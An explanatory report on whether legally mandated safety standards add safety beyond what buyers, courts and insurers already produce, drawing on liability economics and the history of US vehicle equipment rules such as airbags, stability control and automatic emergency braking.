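# Do mandated safety standards add safety beyond what market incentives already produce?

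## What the question asks and how it can be tested

A mandated safety standard is a safety requirement that the law enforces with a penalty or a ban on sales. Governments apply such standards to cars, medicines, medical devices, aircraft and, more recently, software. Legislators are now writing them for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Firms in these industries also have market incentives, which are reasons to invest in safety that would exist without a mandate. Buyers prefer safer products, accidents damage a firm's reputation, and insurers charge riskier firms more. Injured people can also sue, since firms are liable for harm their products cause. How much safety a standard adds depends on what these incentives would have produced without it.

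Official tallies often credit a law with every life a safety feature saves, even if carmakers had already put the feature in most new cars before the law required it. In a news release, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) credited its standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. One of the studies behind the release, *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), attributed 63 percent of the benefits, in money terms, to the federal vehicle standards (FMVSS) and 37 percent to equipment that carmakers fitted voluntarily. Even this split rests on an assumption about what carmakers would have gone on to do without the standards.

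### Kinds of mandated standard

Mandated standards differ in what they ask of a firm, and the difference affects how easily anyone can measure their results.

| Kind | What the law demands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Required equipment | A particular device or material | Seat belts in every new car |
| Required performance | A result in a test, whatever the design | An electrical part that passes a shock-resistance test |
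| Approval before sale | An authority's review of the evidence before the product reaches buyers | A new medicine |
| Certification | A formal finding that the product meets a written standard | A new aircraft design |
| Required process | A way of managing risk inside the firm | A safety management programme at a chemical plant |
| Required disclosure | Publication of information | Notice to customers after a data breach |

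Who does the certifying varies. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, while an aviation authority issues the certificate for an aircraft.

The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, part of a report on high-hazard industries, sorts rules by whether they require a means or an end, and by whether they target one contributor to a danger or the whole danger. A rule requiring a valve prescribes a means of controlling one contributor. A rule requiring a management programme also prescribes a means, but it targets the whole danger, leaves the firm free to choose its own technology and sets no limit on the risk that remains. Researchers can count management programmes as easily as valves, but the number of programmes is weak evidence of safety.

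The framework also classes liability as a kind of regulation, because a court penalises the harm itself. This report counts liability as a market incentive instead, so the comparison is with a world that still has courts and insurers and lacks only the standard.

### Additional safety, lasting effects and timing effects

A regulator, in the words of the National Academies committee, aims at "a socially desirable outcome that would not occur otherwise". The "otherwise" is the counterfactual: what firms would have done had the standard not existed. Additional safety is the gap between the two, summed over time:

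additional safety = sum over all years of (safety under the standard − safety in the counterfactual)

The level of safety that would exist without a law can change over time. Voluntary adoption may already be rising when the law arrives, and a snapshot from the year before would miss the rise. In Circular A-4, its manual for regulatory analysis, the White House budget office has told agencies since 2003 to consider how the market would evolve without the rule. The Regulatory Studies Center (2023) at George Washington University reported that a 2023 revision also included a baseline that worsens over time if the harm itself would worsen. The budget office withdrew the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

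A standard can have four outcomes, and a single standard can produce several of them at once. It has a lasting effect if it raises safety to a level that firms would never have reached without it, so the yearly gap between safety with and without the standard never closes. It has a timing effect if it only makes firms adopt a safety feature earlier, for example in year one instead of by year four. The gap then closes once firms would have adopted the feature anyway, but the earlier adoption can still save many lives.

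A standard can also affect timing by delaying a product's release, most plausibly where it requires approval before sale. The delay protects people if the product is dangerous but harms them if it would have saved lives. Finally, firms may produce the documents the law requires and change nothing else, which adds cost but no safety.

### An invented example

Suppose that people buy 15 million new cars a year and that a certain safety feature saves one life for every 10,000 cars that have it, over their lifetimes. Without a law, carmakers would fit the feature to 80 percent of new cars in the first year, then to 90, 95 and 100 percent in the next three years. With a law, they would fit it to all new cars from the first year.

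| Year | Share of cars with the feature, no law | Extra cars with the feature under the law | Lives the law adds | Gross count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 3,000,000 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 90% | 1,500,000 | 150 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 95% | 750,000 | 75 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Total | | 5,250,000 | 525 | 6,000 |

The law saves 525 more lives than the market would have saved alone, all in the first three years. A gross count, in which every car with the feature is attributed to the law, gives 6,000 lives saved over the first four years, growing by 1,500 a year after that.

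Now suppose that voluntary fitting would have stalled at 80 percent, perhaps because buyers of the cheapest cars would not pay for the feature. The law then saves an additional 300 lives for each year's sales, indefinitely. Before the law takes effect, the two cases can look alike. Afterwards, every car has the feature in both cases, so we can never tell from sales records which case was true.

Agencies handle this with a convention. Simons and colleagues took the share of vehicles that already complied in the last model year before the agency proposed a rule and held it constant from then on, which in effect assumes that voluntary adoption always stalls at that point. In their own illustration, 30 percent of cars comply in the base year, 50 percent in the next and 100 percent after that, so the standard is credited with 20 percent of cars in the second year and 70 percent in every later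 year. For the invented feature, with 80 percent as the base, the convention credits the law with saving 1,200 lives over four years, when the true figure is 525. It then credits the law with another 300 every year after that.

One reason to count from the proposal is that it signals a rule is coming, so some of the equipment fitted afterwards is a response to the rule and should be credited to it. The convention can also understate the standard's effect, because some voluntary equipment may have fallen short of what the rule later required. Neither point justifies assuming that the voluntary share would have stayed constant for decades.

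### What crash records leave out

Researchers have to estimate the figure of one life per 10,000 cars, which the example treats as known. Police crash reports are the obvious source, but they can mislead. A driver's chance of dying on the road is the chance of crashing multiplied by the chance of dying in a crash. The reports cover only people who crashed, so they don't show how a safety device changes the chance of crashing.

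Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that the resulting selection bias runs through most research on car safety. Cautious people are more likely to wear seat belts and to drive gently, so a comparison of belted and unbelted crash victims attributes the effects of caution to the belt. People may also take greater risks because a product protects them better, which is called offsetting behaviour. A study that includes only people who crashed cannot measure any extra crashes this causes. In their summary, estimates from crash tests and crash records show seat belts reducing deaths by 40 to 60 percent, while studies of whole populations, including everyone who did not crash, show a reduction of roughly 10 percent.

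Part of that gap comes from comparing different quantities. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2023), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, found that "primary" laws, which let police stop a driver for that offence alone, are associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among vehicle occupants. This is the effect of a law, which changes the risk only for people who would otherwise not have worn a belt. If a belt cuts the wearer's risk by 45 percent, and a law persuades 20 more occupants in every 100 to buckle up, deaths fall by about 10 percent, so the two figures can differ without either being biased.

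Still, there is better evidence that the high figures are too high. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data on belt use itself, accounted for people choosing whether to wear a belt, and found a significantly smaller effect than NHTSA was using. They found no significant support for offsetting behaviour, which suggests that the overestimate comes more from who wears belts than from how belted people drive.

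The bias can also run the other way. If the data cover only fatal crashes, a crash is left out when a belt saves the one person at risk, so the data understate how well belts work. Levitt and Porter (2001), in *Sample Selection in the Estimation of Air Bag and Seat Belt Effectiveness*, corrected for this by keeping only crashes in which someone in a different vehicle died. They found seat belts more effective than earlier work had, and air bags less effective. Their correction doesn't resolve the objection about risk-taking, because it also uses only data on crashes.

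### Four ways to estimate the counterfactual

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that a rule affects with the change in a group that it does not. For example, yearly road deaths per 100,000 people might fall from 20 to 15 in states that pass a law, and from 18 to 16 in states that do not. The drop of 2 in the states without the law is used to estimate what would have happened in the other states without it. Deaths in those states fell by 5, so the estimated effect of the law is the remaining 3.

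Comparing changes in safety between states that pass a law and states that don't works only if safety would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the law. If the states that legislate were already improving faster, the estimate of the law's effect is too high. If firms or drivers act before the law takes effect, part of the gain falls in the "before" period and the estimate is usually too low. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) handles both problems together by setting bounds on how large each could be and showing how much the conclusion depends on those bounds.

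A more basic difficulty with product standards is that there is often no unaffected group to compare against. US vehicle equipment rules are federal and bind every carmaker. Much of the best evidence on cars therefore comes from state laws requiring seat belt use. These laws regulate drivers, so they are less useful for judging what equipment manufacturers would have installed without a mandate.

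Staggered-adoption studies compare states that pass similar laws in different years. New York introduced the first US seat-belt law in the mid-1980s, and 49 states had one by 1995. Each state can serve as a comparison for the others until its own law takes effect, and a coincidental event in any single year, such as a recession, distorts the estimated effect less.

When states pass laws in different years, the standard regression can misestimate the laws' effect, a problem economists worked out only in the past decade. Suppose state A passes its law in 1986 and state B in 1990. The regression estimates the effect of B's law partly by comparing B with A, which already has a law. If the effect of A's law is still growing, the regression subtracts that growth from the estimated effect of B's law. In an extreme case, the overall estimate is negative even though the law helped in every state.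 Newer estimators avoid this by comparing each state only with states that have no law yet.

To see how often the flaw changes a published result, *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?* (Hull, 2026) used AI agents to rerun 1,430 such estimates from 116 economics papers. Switching to a newer method reversed the sign in 12 to 15 percent of comparisons, but much of that was noise, and Hull put the chance of a statistically significant result with the wrong sign at 0.7 to 2.4 percent. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (Proserpio, 2026) reran 355 estimates from 40 papers and found more frequent sign changes, in 18 to 25 percent of comparisons. Disagreement was concentrated partly in designs where every unit eventually gets the treatment. Seat-belt laws come close to that, because all but one state has them. The flaw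 seems to have done little harm on this topic, since Anderson and colleagues applied one of the newer estimators and their results agree with those of Cohen and Einav.

Researchers can test whether a safety rule adds anything by looking at what happens after it is repealed. If firms cut back on safety, the rule was keeping safety above the level that market incentives alone would produce. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret. Market incentives may have been sufficient all along, or the rule may have had a lasting effect because factories have retooled and buyers now expect the feature. Firms may also expect a later government to bring the rule back. Regulators are likely to repeal the rules that matter least, so a harmless repeal is weak evidence about the rules they keep.

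Comparing countries can show what data from a single country cannot, such as what carmakers sell where the law requires almost nothing. But countries with strict rules also tend to be richer, with better roads and busier courts, and their buyers would pay for more safety anyway, so the rules look more effective than they are. Trade can make the rules look less effective than they are. A manufacturer that redesigns a product for a large regulated market may sell the same design everywhere, which gives unregulated countries some of the benefit and narrows the difference in safety.

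All four designs need enough accidents to count. Cary Coglianese and Thomas Menzies pointed out in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) that rules against rare catastrophes are inherently hard to assess for this reason. If a disaster strikes at random, on average once in ten years, the chance of a decade without one is about 37 percent. A rule that halves the risk raises that chance to about 61 percent, so a decade with no disaster, or with just one, is weak evidence of whether the rule worked. Researchers then have to judge whether a required process has changed more than the paperwork by looking at what firms do differently, such as the hazards they fix or the products they hold back.

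## How buyers, courts and insurers push firms towards safety

Four market incentives push a firm towards safety: what buyers will pay for it, the sales and share value the firm loses after a failure, liability, and insurance. A mandated standard can add the most safety where these incentives are weak.

### Buyers and lost sales

Buyers reward safety when they can see it. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the example of a guard that adds $25 to the cost of a chainsaw and saves its owner $100 in accident losses. Buyers who know this will pay the extra $25, and a maker that leaves the guard off will lose them to competitors. Volvo has charged a premium for its cars, apparently because of their crash-test results and safety features. Cirrus became the best-selling maker of four-seat, single-engine aircraft partly by fitting a parachute that lowers the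 whole plane.

Buyers can also punish a failure quickly. Tylenol's market share fell from 35 to 5 percent in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Odwalla's juice sales dropped 90 percent in 1996 after an E. coli outbreak killed one customer and made sixty ill. Audi sold 74,000 cars in the United States in 1985 but only about 23,000 three years later, after reports that its cars accelerated without warning.

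Even these extreme cases show limits to market pressure. A US government study later blamed drivers for the Audi incidents, so the company lost sales over a defect its cars may not have had. Tamper-resistant packaging and free coupons helped Tylenol recover to 24 percent of the market by the end of 1982. Polinsky and Shavell also accept that a firm may lose few or no sales if the harm is small, rare, delayed, concealed or hard to connect to the product.

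### Share prices after recalls

Investors who expect lost sales and lawsuits will sell a firm's shares as soon as they hear of a safety problem. Economists measure this with event studies, which compare the share price after an announcement with the price predicted from the movement of the whole market. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, applied the method to drug and car recalls, including 63 car recalls between 1975 and 1981. Shares fell at both the recalling firms and their competitors. The recalling firms' shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of the recalls, which suggests that investors also expected damage to the firms' reputations.

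Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) reexamined the car recalls and found little evidence of significant losses, either for the recalling firms or for their competitors. Later work on other products suggests that recalls do reduce shareholder wealth, though often only slightly. Davidson and Worrell (1992), in *The effect of product recall announcements on shareholder wealth*, found that firms outside the car industry lost value after recalls, and lost more when they had to replace the product. Pork Business' *Meat and Poultry Recalls* describes a study in which shares fell by an average of 0.63 percent within five days of a recall, and by 1.15 percent when the recall involved a health hazard. For a company worth $10 billion, a fall of 1.15 percent is $115 million.

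The effect of a recall on competitors matters because it shows who pays for a failure. If a recall makes people distrust the whole industry, as Jarrell and Peltzman's results suggest, part of the cost falls on firms that did nothing wrong. If buyers switch to competitors instead, careful firms gain. *Product Recalls and Security Prices*, a study of 1,460 US recalls between 1990 and 2014, found the second pattern, with short-term gains for rivals when a recall was announced.

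None of this shows how investors would react without regulation. US law requires carmakers to notify owners of safety defects and repair them for free, so Marcus and Bromiley (1988), in *The Rationale for Regulation*, class recalls as a type of regulation, alongside restrictions before sale and controls on how people use a product. Without the duties to notify and repair, a firm might keep quiet about a defect and investors might never hear of it.

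A fall in share value also deters carelessness only if managers respond to it. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, followed 27 carmakers from 1995 to 2011 and found that larger recalls led to fewer later injuries and recalls, partly because the cars became more reliable. Some of that improvement could be a return to normal after an unusually bad year.

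### Courts and insurers

US courts hold manufacturers liable for three main kinds of defect: a design less safe than a reasonable alternative, a manufacturing fault in a particular unit, and a missing or inadequate warning. Polinsky and Shavell estimate that plaintiffs filed roughly 79,000 product liability cases in 2006.

The incentive that courts create depends on the legal rule. Under negligence, a firm pays for harm it causes only if it took less care than the court requires, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the theory, shows that either rule leads firms to take the right amount of care if courts judge care correctly and firms pay for the harm in full. Strict liability also raises the price of a product that remains dangerous despite all reasonable care, so people buy less of it.

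Insurance can weaken a firm's incentive to take care, because the insurer pays the claim, but the effect depends on whether the insurer can check the firm's precautions. Suppose a firm insures against a $1 billion claim, and a precaution cuts the yearly chance of that claim from 2 to 1 percent. An insurer that can check the precaution can lower a fair premium from $20 million to $10 million, so the firm still gains what the precaution saves. The insurer could also require the precaution as a condition of cover. If the insurer can't check, the premium stays the same whatever the firm does. Insurers then typically cover only part of the loss, which leaves the firm with some reason to take care, but a weaker one.

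### The firm's choice of precaution

A simple formula shows how much precaution a firm will buy. The firm chooses its spending on precaution, x, to minimise

x + p(x) · q · min(D, A)

Here p(x) is the chance of harm, which falls as the firm's spending x rises, and q is the chance that the firm is held responsible. D is the damage and A is the firm's assets. A firm held responsible pays min(D, A), the smaller of the two, because it cannot pay more than it has. Society's cost is x + p(x) · D, since the victims suffer the damage whether or not anyone pays for it.

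Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion harm from 2 percent to 1 percent. The firm has $1 billion in assets and is certain to be held responsible, so q = 1.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precaution | $0 | $50 million |
| Expected harm | $200 million | $100 million |
| Total cost to society | $200 million | $150 million |
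| Firm's expected payment | $20 million | $10 million |
| Total cost to the firm | $20 million | $60 million |

The precaution is worth $100 million to society but only $10 million to the firm, so the firm doesn't buy it. It would buy it only if it had more than $5 billion in assets.

Damage to the firm's reputation does not remove this ceiling. If A includes the value of the firm's future profits, lost sales and court awards together can cost shareholders no more than A. Buyers can change the result by paying extra in advance for a safer product. If they would pay at least $40 million more in total, the firm would recover enough of the $50 million to make the precaution worthwhile. Buyers will pay extra only if they can see the precaution and it protects them.

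### Where the incentives fall short

Buyers put less pressure on firms when they cannot tell which products are safer. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a used-car market in which buyers cannot tell good cars from bad. They offer the price of an average car, owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and the average gets worse. Shavell derived a similar result for safety. Without liability, if buyers know a product's average risk but not the risk of each brand, no firm spends anything on care, because it cannot charge more for a safer product. A chainsaw maker that fitted the guard would only make its saws $25 more expensive than its competitors' saws.

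Liability can push firms towards safety even when buyers know nothing about a risk in advance, because a court can make the firm pay after an accident. Independent tests, such as crash-test ratings for cars, can help buyers see how safe a product is. Warranties are less reliable, because buyers who underestimate a risk will also undervalue a warranty against it and may choose a cheaper product without one.

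Buyers have little reason to pay for the protection of third parties, even if they understand the risk. An explosion at a chemical plant can destroy the homes of neighbours who may never have bought anything from it. In such cases, the pressure on firms comes mainly from liability and from the insurers who cover it. Polinsky and Shavell doubt the value of making firms liable to their customers, but for this reason they think the case for liability to strangers is stronger.

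Liability is also weaker when the harm exceeds the firm's assets. Lawyers call a firm that cannot pay for the harm it does "judgment-proof", and Shavell analysed the problem in a 1986 article. The formula implies that such a firm undervalues any reduction in the chance of harm and may place no value on reducing the size of a disaster. In the example, a precaution that limited the damage from $10 billion to $2 billion would save society $8 billion in an accident, but the firm would lose its $1 billion either way. Insurance does not solve this problem by itself, because a firm with $1 billion to lose has little reason to buy cover for more than that.

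Harm that is hard to trace lowers q. Courts traditionally hold a firm liable only if it is more likely than not to have caused the harm. Suppose 100 people near a factory develop cancer and pollution from the factory caused 20 of the cases, but nobody can tell which. The chance that the factory caused any given case is 20 percent, so the factory pays nothing. If it had caused 60 of the cases, it would pay for all 100. Courts have sometimes made firms pay in proportion to the probability instead. The factory would then pay 20 percent of each victim's losses, which in total equals the harm it caused.

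These weaknesses can combine. A firm with $6 billion in assets would buy the $50 million precaution if it were certain to be held responsible, because the precaution would save it $60 million in expected payments. If the chance of being held responsible were 80 percent, the saving would fall to $48 million and the firm would not buy it.

### When rules do better than lawsuits

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared liability and regulation on four points. Liability usually has the advantage on knowledge, since firms tend to know more than regulators about the risks of their products and the cost of reducing them. It also tends to cost less to administer, because courts act only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to supervise firms that would never have caused any. Regulation has the advantage when firms could not pay for the harm, or when victims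 would probably not sue.

A rule can work on the firm with $1 billion in assets because the penalty doesn't have to match the harm. The threat of a sales ban is enough if complying costs the firm less than its business is worth. But the regulator has to choose the right precaution. If the $50 million measure cut the chance of disaster only from 2 to 1.8 percent, the firm would have to spend $50 million to prevent $20 million of expected harm.

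Shavell concluded that societies broadly make sensible choices, leaving everyday accidents mainly to the courts and regulating major hazards to health and the environment. Many industries, however, face both liability and regulation. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen make the case for using both in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1987), a working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in revised form in 1990. Their argument starts from a firm that does not know how much care a court will require under negligence, and it does not depend on firms going bankrupt or escaping lawsuits.

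In this invented example, a firm can pay for all the harm it causes and chooses among four levels of spending on care. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Spending on care | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Firm's cost if the court's standard is fairly clear | Firm's cost if the standard is very unclear | Firm's cost if the standard is unclear and a rule requires at least 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
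| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 110 | Not allowed |
| 30 | 125 | 155 | 155 | **95** | 155 |
| 50 | 100 | **150** | 100 | 100 | **146** |
| 80 | 90 | 170 | **80** | 122 | 161 |

Suppose a firm can spend 30, 50 or 80 on safety, and 50 is best for society. If the firm is fairly sure that a court will require about 50, its chance of losing a lawsuit is 100 percent at 30, 50 percent at 50 and zero at 80. It spends too much, 80, because the extra 30 removes all risk of liability. If the legal standard is very unclear, those chances might be 52, 50 and 47 percent. The firm then spends only 30, because spending more barely improves its chances in court.

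Suppose a rule requires the firm to spend at least 30. The firm was already spending that much, but Kolstad and colleagues assume that it no longer expects any court to accept less. This removes the 48 percent chance that the court's standard would have been below 30, and raises the firm's chances of losing to 100, 96 and 90 percent. The firm now spends 50. They therefore conclude that, where firms also face liability, the best legal minimum is generally below the level of care that society wants. If liability already makes firms too careful, a minimum makes them even more so.

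The result depends heavily on that assumption about courts. A compliance defence, which protects a firm from liability if it has met a regulatory requirement, would reverse the effect. The firm in the example would then spend only 30, so a legislature that grants such a defence needs to set the requirement at the full level of care it wants. The original proof also had a gap, which Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) closed by adding an assumption they call mild. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* supports using both liability and regulation for a different reason. It shows that negligence liability alone can be inefficient when victims die or suffer serious injury, because compensation is then only partial.

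### How much liability adds to markets and rules

A lawsuit improves safety only if it leads firms to take precautions that buyers and regulators would not have brought about anyway. Polinsky and Shavell's main argument is that lawsuits probably add little safety for widely sold products, because journalists and regulators watch those products closely.

Their evidence comes from three industries in which lawsuits increased sharply. Makers of small private aircraft paid $24 million to defend and settle claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, yet the fatal accident rate fell more slowly after liability expanded than before. Lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987, but the vaccine stayed essentially the same. For cars, John Graham's regression on deaths from 1950 to 1988 found no significant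 effect of liability. He also examined five safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, and judged that other pressures would eventually have produced every improvement. Liability may have brought some of them sooner.

Polinsky and Shavell weigh these modest benefits against the cost of the system. For every dollar victims receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses.

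Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that a few studies with crude data cannot justify such scepticism. Two earlier reviews of the same literature had reached no firm conclusion. Aircraft and vaccines are also unusual products, because much of what makes an aircraft safe is needed for it to fly, so its maker would work hard on safety even without lawsuits, and biology limits how far a manufacturer can redesign a vaccine. Goldberg and Zipursky point instead to a 1983 study in which executives of large firms said that liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, although its signals were often vague.

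They also object that Polinsky and Shavell judge liability more harshly than its alternatives. Buyers can take years to learn of a danger. Defective Firestone tyres, for example, probably caused several hundred deaths before the recall. Lawsuits can uncover facts that journalists report and regulators act on, so removing liability would weaken the other pressures on firms. And if liability and regulation duplicate each other, that is as much a reason to cut regulation as to cut liability.

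In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) reply to their critics that analysts normally judge one policy while taking the others as given. They add that the critics cite no study finding that product liability reduced accident rates, and never weigh its legal costs.

The lack of evidence that liability improves safety weakens the case for it, but the studies are not strong enough to show that liability has no effect. Most of them compare accident trends over time without an unaffected group. Interviews with executives record what managers believed, not whether fewer people were hurt.

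The objection about duplication applies equally to mandated standards. If either a rule or the fear of lawsuits would be enough to put a guard on every chainsaw, removing just one changes nothing, so each appears useless when studied alone. A study that finds a standard added little safety in a country with active courts does not show that it would add little where courts are weak. Findings about chainsaws or cars also don't carry over easily to a product that could do more damage than its maker could pay for, mostly to people who never bought it. Buyers have little reason to prevent that kind of harm, and courts can recover only a fraction of the cost.

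## Car equipment rules and what carmakers would have fitted anyway

American carmakers have fairly strong market incentives to make cars safe, because buyers compare safety and courts and insurers are active. Cars are therefore a good test of what equipment rules add to such incentives. NHTSA's headline figure is more than 860,000 lives saved. Simons and colleagues credit 552,174 of these, or 64 percent, to the standards themselves and the other 310,000 or so to equipment that carmakers fitted voluntarily.

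### How NHTSA counts lives and costs

The method comes from earlier work at the agency. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Kahane (2015) used a national census of fatal crashes and NHTSA's estimates of how well each device works to calculate how many people would have died if vehicles had none of the devices. For example, if 800 people die in a year in cars with a device that cuts the risk of death by 20 percent, 1,000 would have died without it, so the estimate is 200 lives saved.

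Kahane's total was 613,501 lives saved from 1960 to 2012. It includes 115 in 1960, eight years before the first federal standard, when a few people used lap belts. It also includes lives saved by improvements that no standard required, such as pretensioners, which tighten a seat belt in a crash.

Carmakers fit some safety equipment voluntarily, so cars with no safety equipment are a poor baseline for judging standards. Simons and colleagues therefore divide the lives saved between standards and voluntary fitting. The share credited to standards rises steeply over time.

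| Year | Lives saved by equipment | Credited to standards | Standards' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 812 | 143 | 18% |
| 1986 | 8,573 | 4,370 | 51% |
| 2007 | 30,457 | 20,771 | 68% |
| 2019 | 40,099 | 27,723 | 69% |

Simons and colleagues explain that the early benefits came mainly from equipment many vehicles already had, while later standards took effect much earlier in a technology's spread. They hold the voluntary share fixed at its level just before NHTSA proposes a rule, which exaggerates the trend. When NHTSA proposes a rule early, that share is still low, so the standard gets credit for nearly all later adoption.

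Some of the 552,174 lives credited to equipment rules were also saved by changes in people's behavior. Fewer than 15 percent of people wore seat belts in 1983, fifteen years after federal law required belts in new cars. By 2007 more than 80 percent did. Simons and colleagues attribute much of the rise in lives saved over that period to belt use, so state laws requiring people to buckle up deserve part of the credit. The totals exclude the cost of campaigns for belt use.

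*Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS* (Simons 2024) estimates costs largely from teardown studies, in which engineers take vehicles apart and price the components. The average 2019 car carried $2,428 of equipment linked to the standards, about 9 percent of the car's cost. That figure excludes anything every 1965 model already had, but includes equipment carmakers added before a standard required it. The paper attributes $1,604 to the standards and $823 to voluntary fitting. Over all 52 years, the standards account for $586 billion of the $1.05 trillion total cost, or 56 percent, including the fuel cars burn to carry the extra weight.

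Dividing costs by lives saved gives about $1.1 million for each life credited to the standards and $1.5 million for each life credited to voluntary equipment, without counting injuries prevented. The required equipment therefore cost no more per life saved than the equipment carmakers chose to fit, although this comparison depends on the same frozen shares. If carmakers would eventually have fitted enough of the required equipment to save half of the 552,174 people anyway, the standards still saved about 276,000, or more than 5,000 a year. How realistic that assumption is depends on the history of each device.

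### Frontal airbags

General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with frontal airbags in the mid-1970s and then dropped them. In 1984 the Transportation Department ordered carmakers to phase in automatic protection for people in the front seats, covering all new cars by model year 1990. Carmakers could comply with airbags or with seat belts that fastened themselves. Congress removed that choice in 1991 by requiring airbags in cars from model year 1998 and in light trucks (pickups, SUVs and vans) from model year 1999.

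The cost figures from Simons and colleagues suggest that these deadlines mattered. The cost of equipment they attribute to standards rose from $381 per car in model year 1989 to $559 in 1990. The equivalent cost for light trucks, which did not yet have to provide automatic protection, barely changed, from $231 to $235. It later rose from $337 per truck in 1993 to $794 in 1998, as similar deadlines took effect for trucks. These figures cover all standards and include automatic belts, so they are only a rough guide to airbag costs.

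There is also evidence that buyers' demand was leading carmakers to fit airbags. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2024), a draft study of driver-assistance systems, cites 1995 work by Mannering and Winston, who found that motorists were on average willing to pay what an airbag cost. Carmakers were steadily fitting airbags to the vehicles whose buyers would pay for them. But they already had to provide some form of automatic protection, and an airbag was one way to comply. Buyers' willingness to pay therefore shows that most cars would probably have had airbags eventually, but we can infer little from it about how soon, or about buyers who valued an airbag at less than its price.

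### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid. Mercedes-Benz first sold it in 1995. In September 2006 NHTSA proposed requiring it, and the final rule of 2007 covered every new car and light truck by model year 2012. Side airbags spread over the same years. No rule specifically requires them, but carmakers used them to pass a tougher side-impact test that NHTSA adopted in 2007.

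| Share of new vehicles | 2004 | 2007 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control, cars | 12.5% | 20.2% | Required in all |
| Stability control, light trucks | 16.8% | 49.4% | Required in all |
| Side airbags for the torso, cars | 23% | 57% | 100% |
| Side airbags for the torso, light trucks | 20% | 32% | 91% |
| Side curtains for the head, cars | 19% | 61% | 96% |
| Side curtains for the head, light trucks | 13% | 47% | 96% |

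Carmakers were quickly adding stability control before the standard required it, especially to light trucks, which roll over more easily. If model year 2007 is the base, the convention used by Simons and colleagues would attribute stability control in about 80 percent of new cars and 51 percent of new light trucks to the standard.

NHTSA's impact analysis for the 2007 rule used a very different baseline, based on carmakers' production plans. Under those plans, 71 percent of model-year 2011 vehicles would have had stability control without a rule, so the standard would add it to only 29 percent. For cars, the retrospective count gives the standard almost three times as much credit as this forecast did.

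The forecast probably understates the standard's effect. Congress had ordered a rule to reduce rollovers in 2005, so carmakers who drew up plans in 2006 had reason to expect a requirement. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the 2024 rule on emergency braking, reports that stability control and rear-view cameras each reached only about 70 percent of vehicles while the agency was promoting them through its consumer ratings. This suggests that the market was slow to equip some vehicles, though it can't show that the market would never have equipped them.

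The stability control rule seems to have had a large effect on how soon carmakers fitted the equipment, and a lasting effect of unknown size on the vehicles that lagged. Even the smaller estimate matters, because 29 percent of a year's sales is several million vehicles.

### Automatic emergency braking

An automatic emergency braking system uses sensors to detect an imminent crash, and brakes if the driver has not braked hard enough or at all. Carmakers were voluntarily fitting these systems to close to 100 percent of new cars before any mandate took effect.

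In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99 percent of the US market promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all their vehicles, with a deadline of September 2022 for most light vehicles. NHTSA brokered the commitment with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. By NHTSA's count, about 90 percent of the light vehicles built in 2022 had some form of the system.

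Carmakers had committed to fitting automatic braking to heavier pickups and vans, between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds, by 2026. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that they had met this final target. Stellantis was the last of the five firms that sell such vehicles to fit the system to all of its own.

The commitment is imperfect evidence of what the market would do alone, because a regulator helped negotiate it and carmakers could hope that a promise would delay a rule. It did show that an industry can put a device in almost every vehicle with no penalty for failure. But the promised device was weak, and the 2024 rule, which Congress ordered in 2021, requires far more.

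| | 2016 commitment | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | At least 95 percent of each carmaker's | All new light vehicles |
| Test speeds | 12 and 25 mph | Up to 62 mph behind another vehicle |
| Result required | Slow by 10 mph in one test, or by 5 mph in both | No contact |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Avoid them in daylight and darkness, at up to 45 mph |
| If the carmaker falls short | No legal penalty | It may not sell the vehicle |

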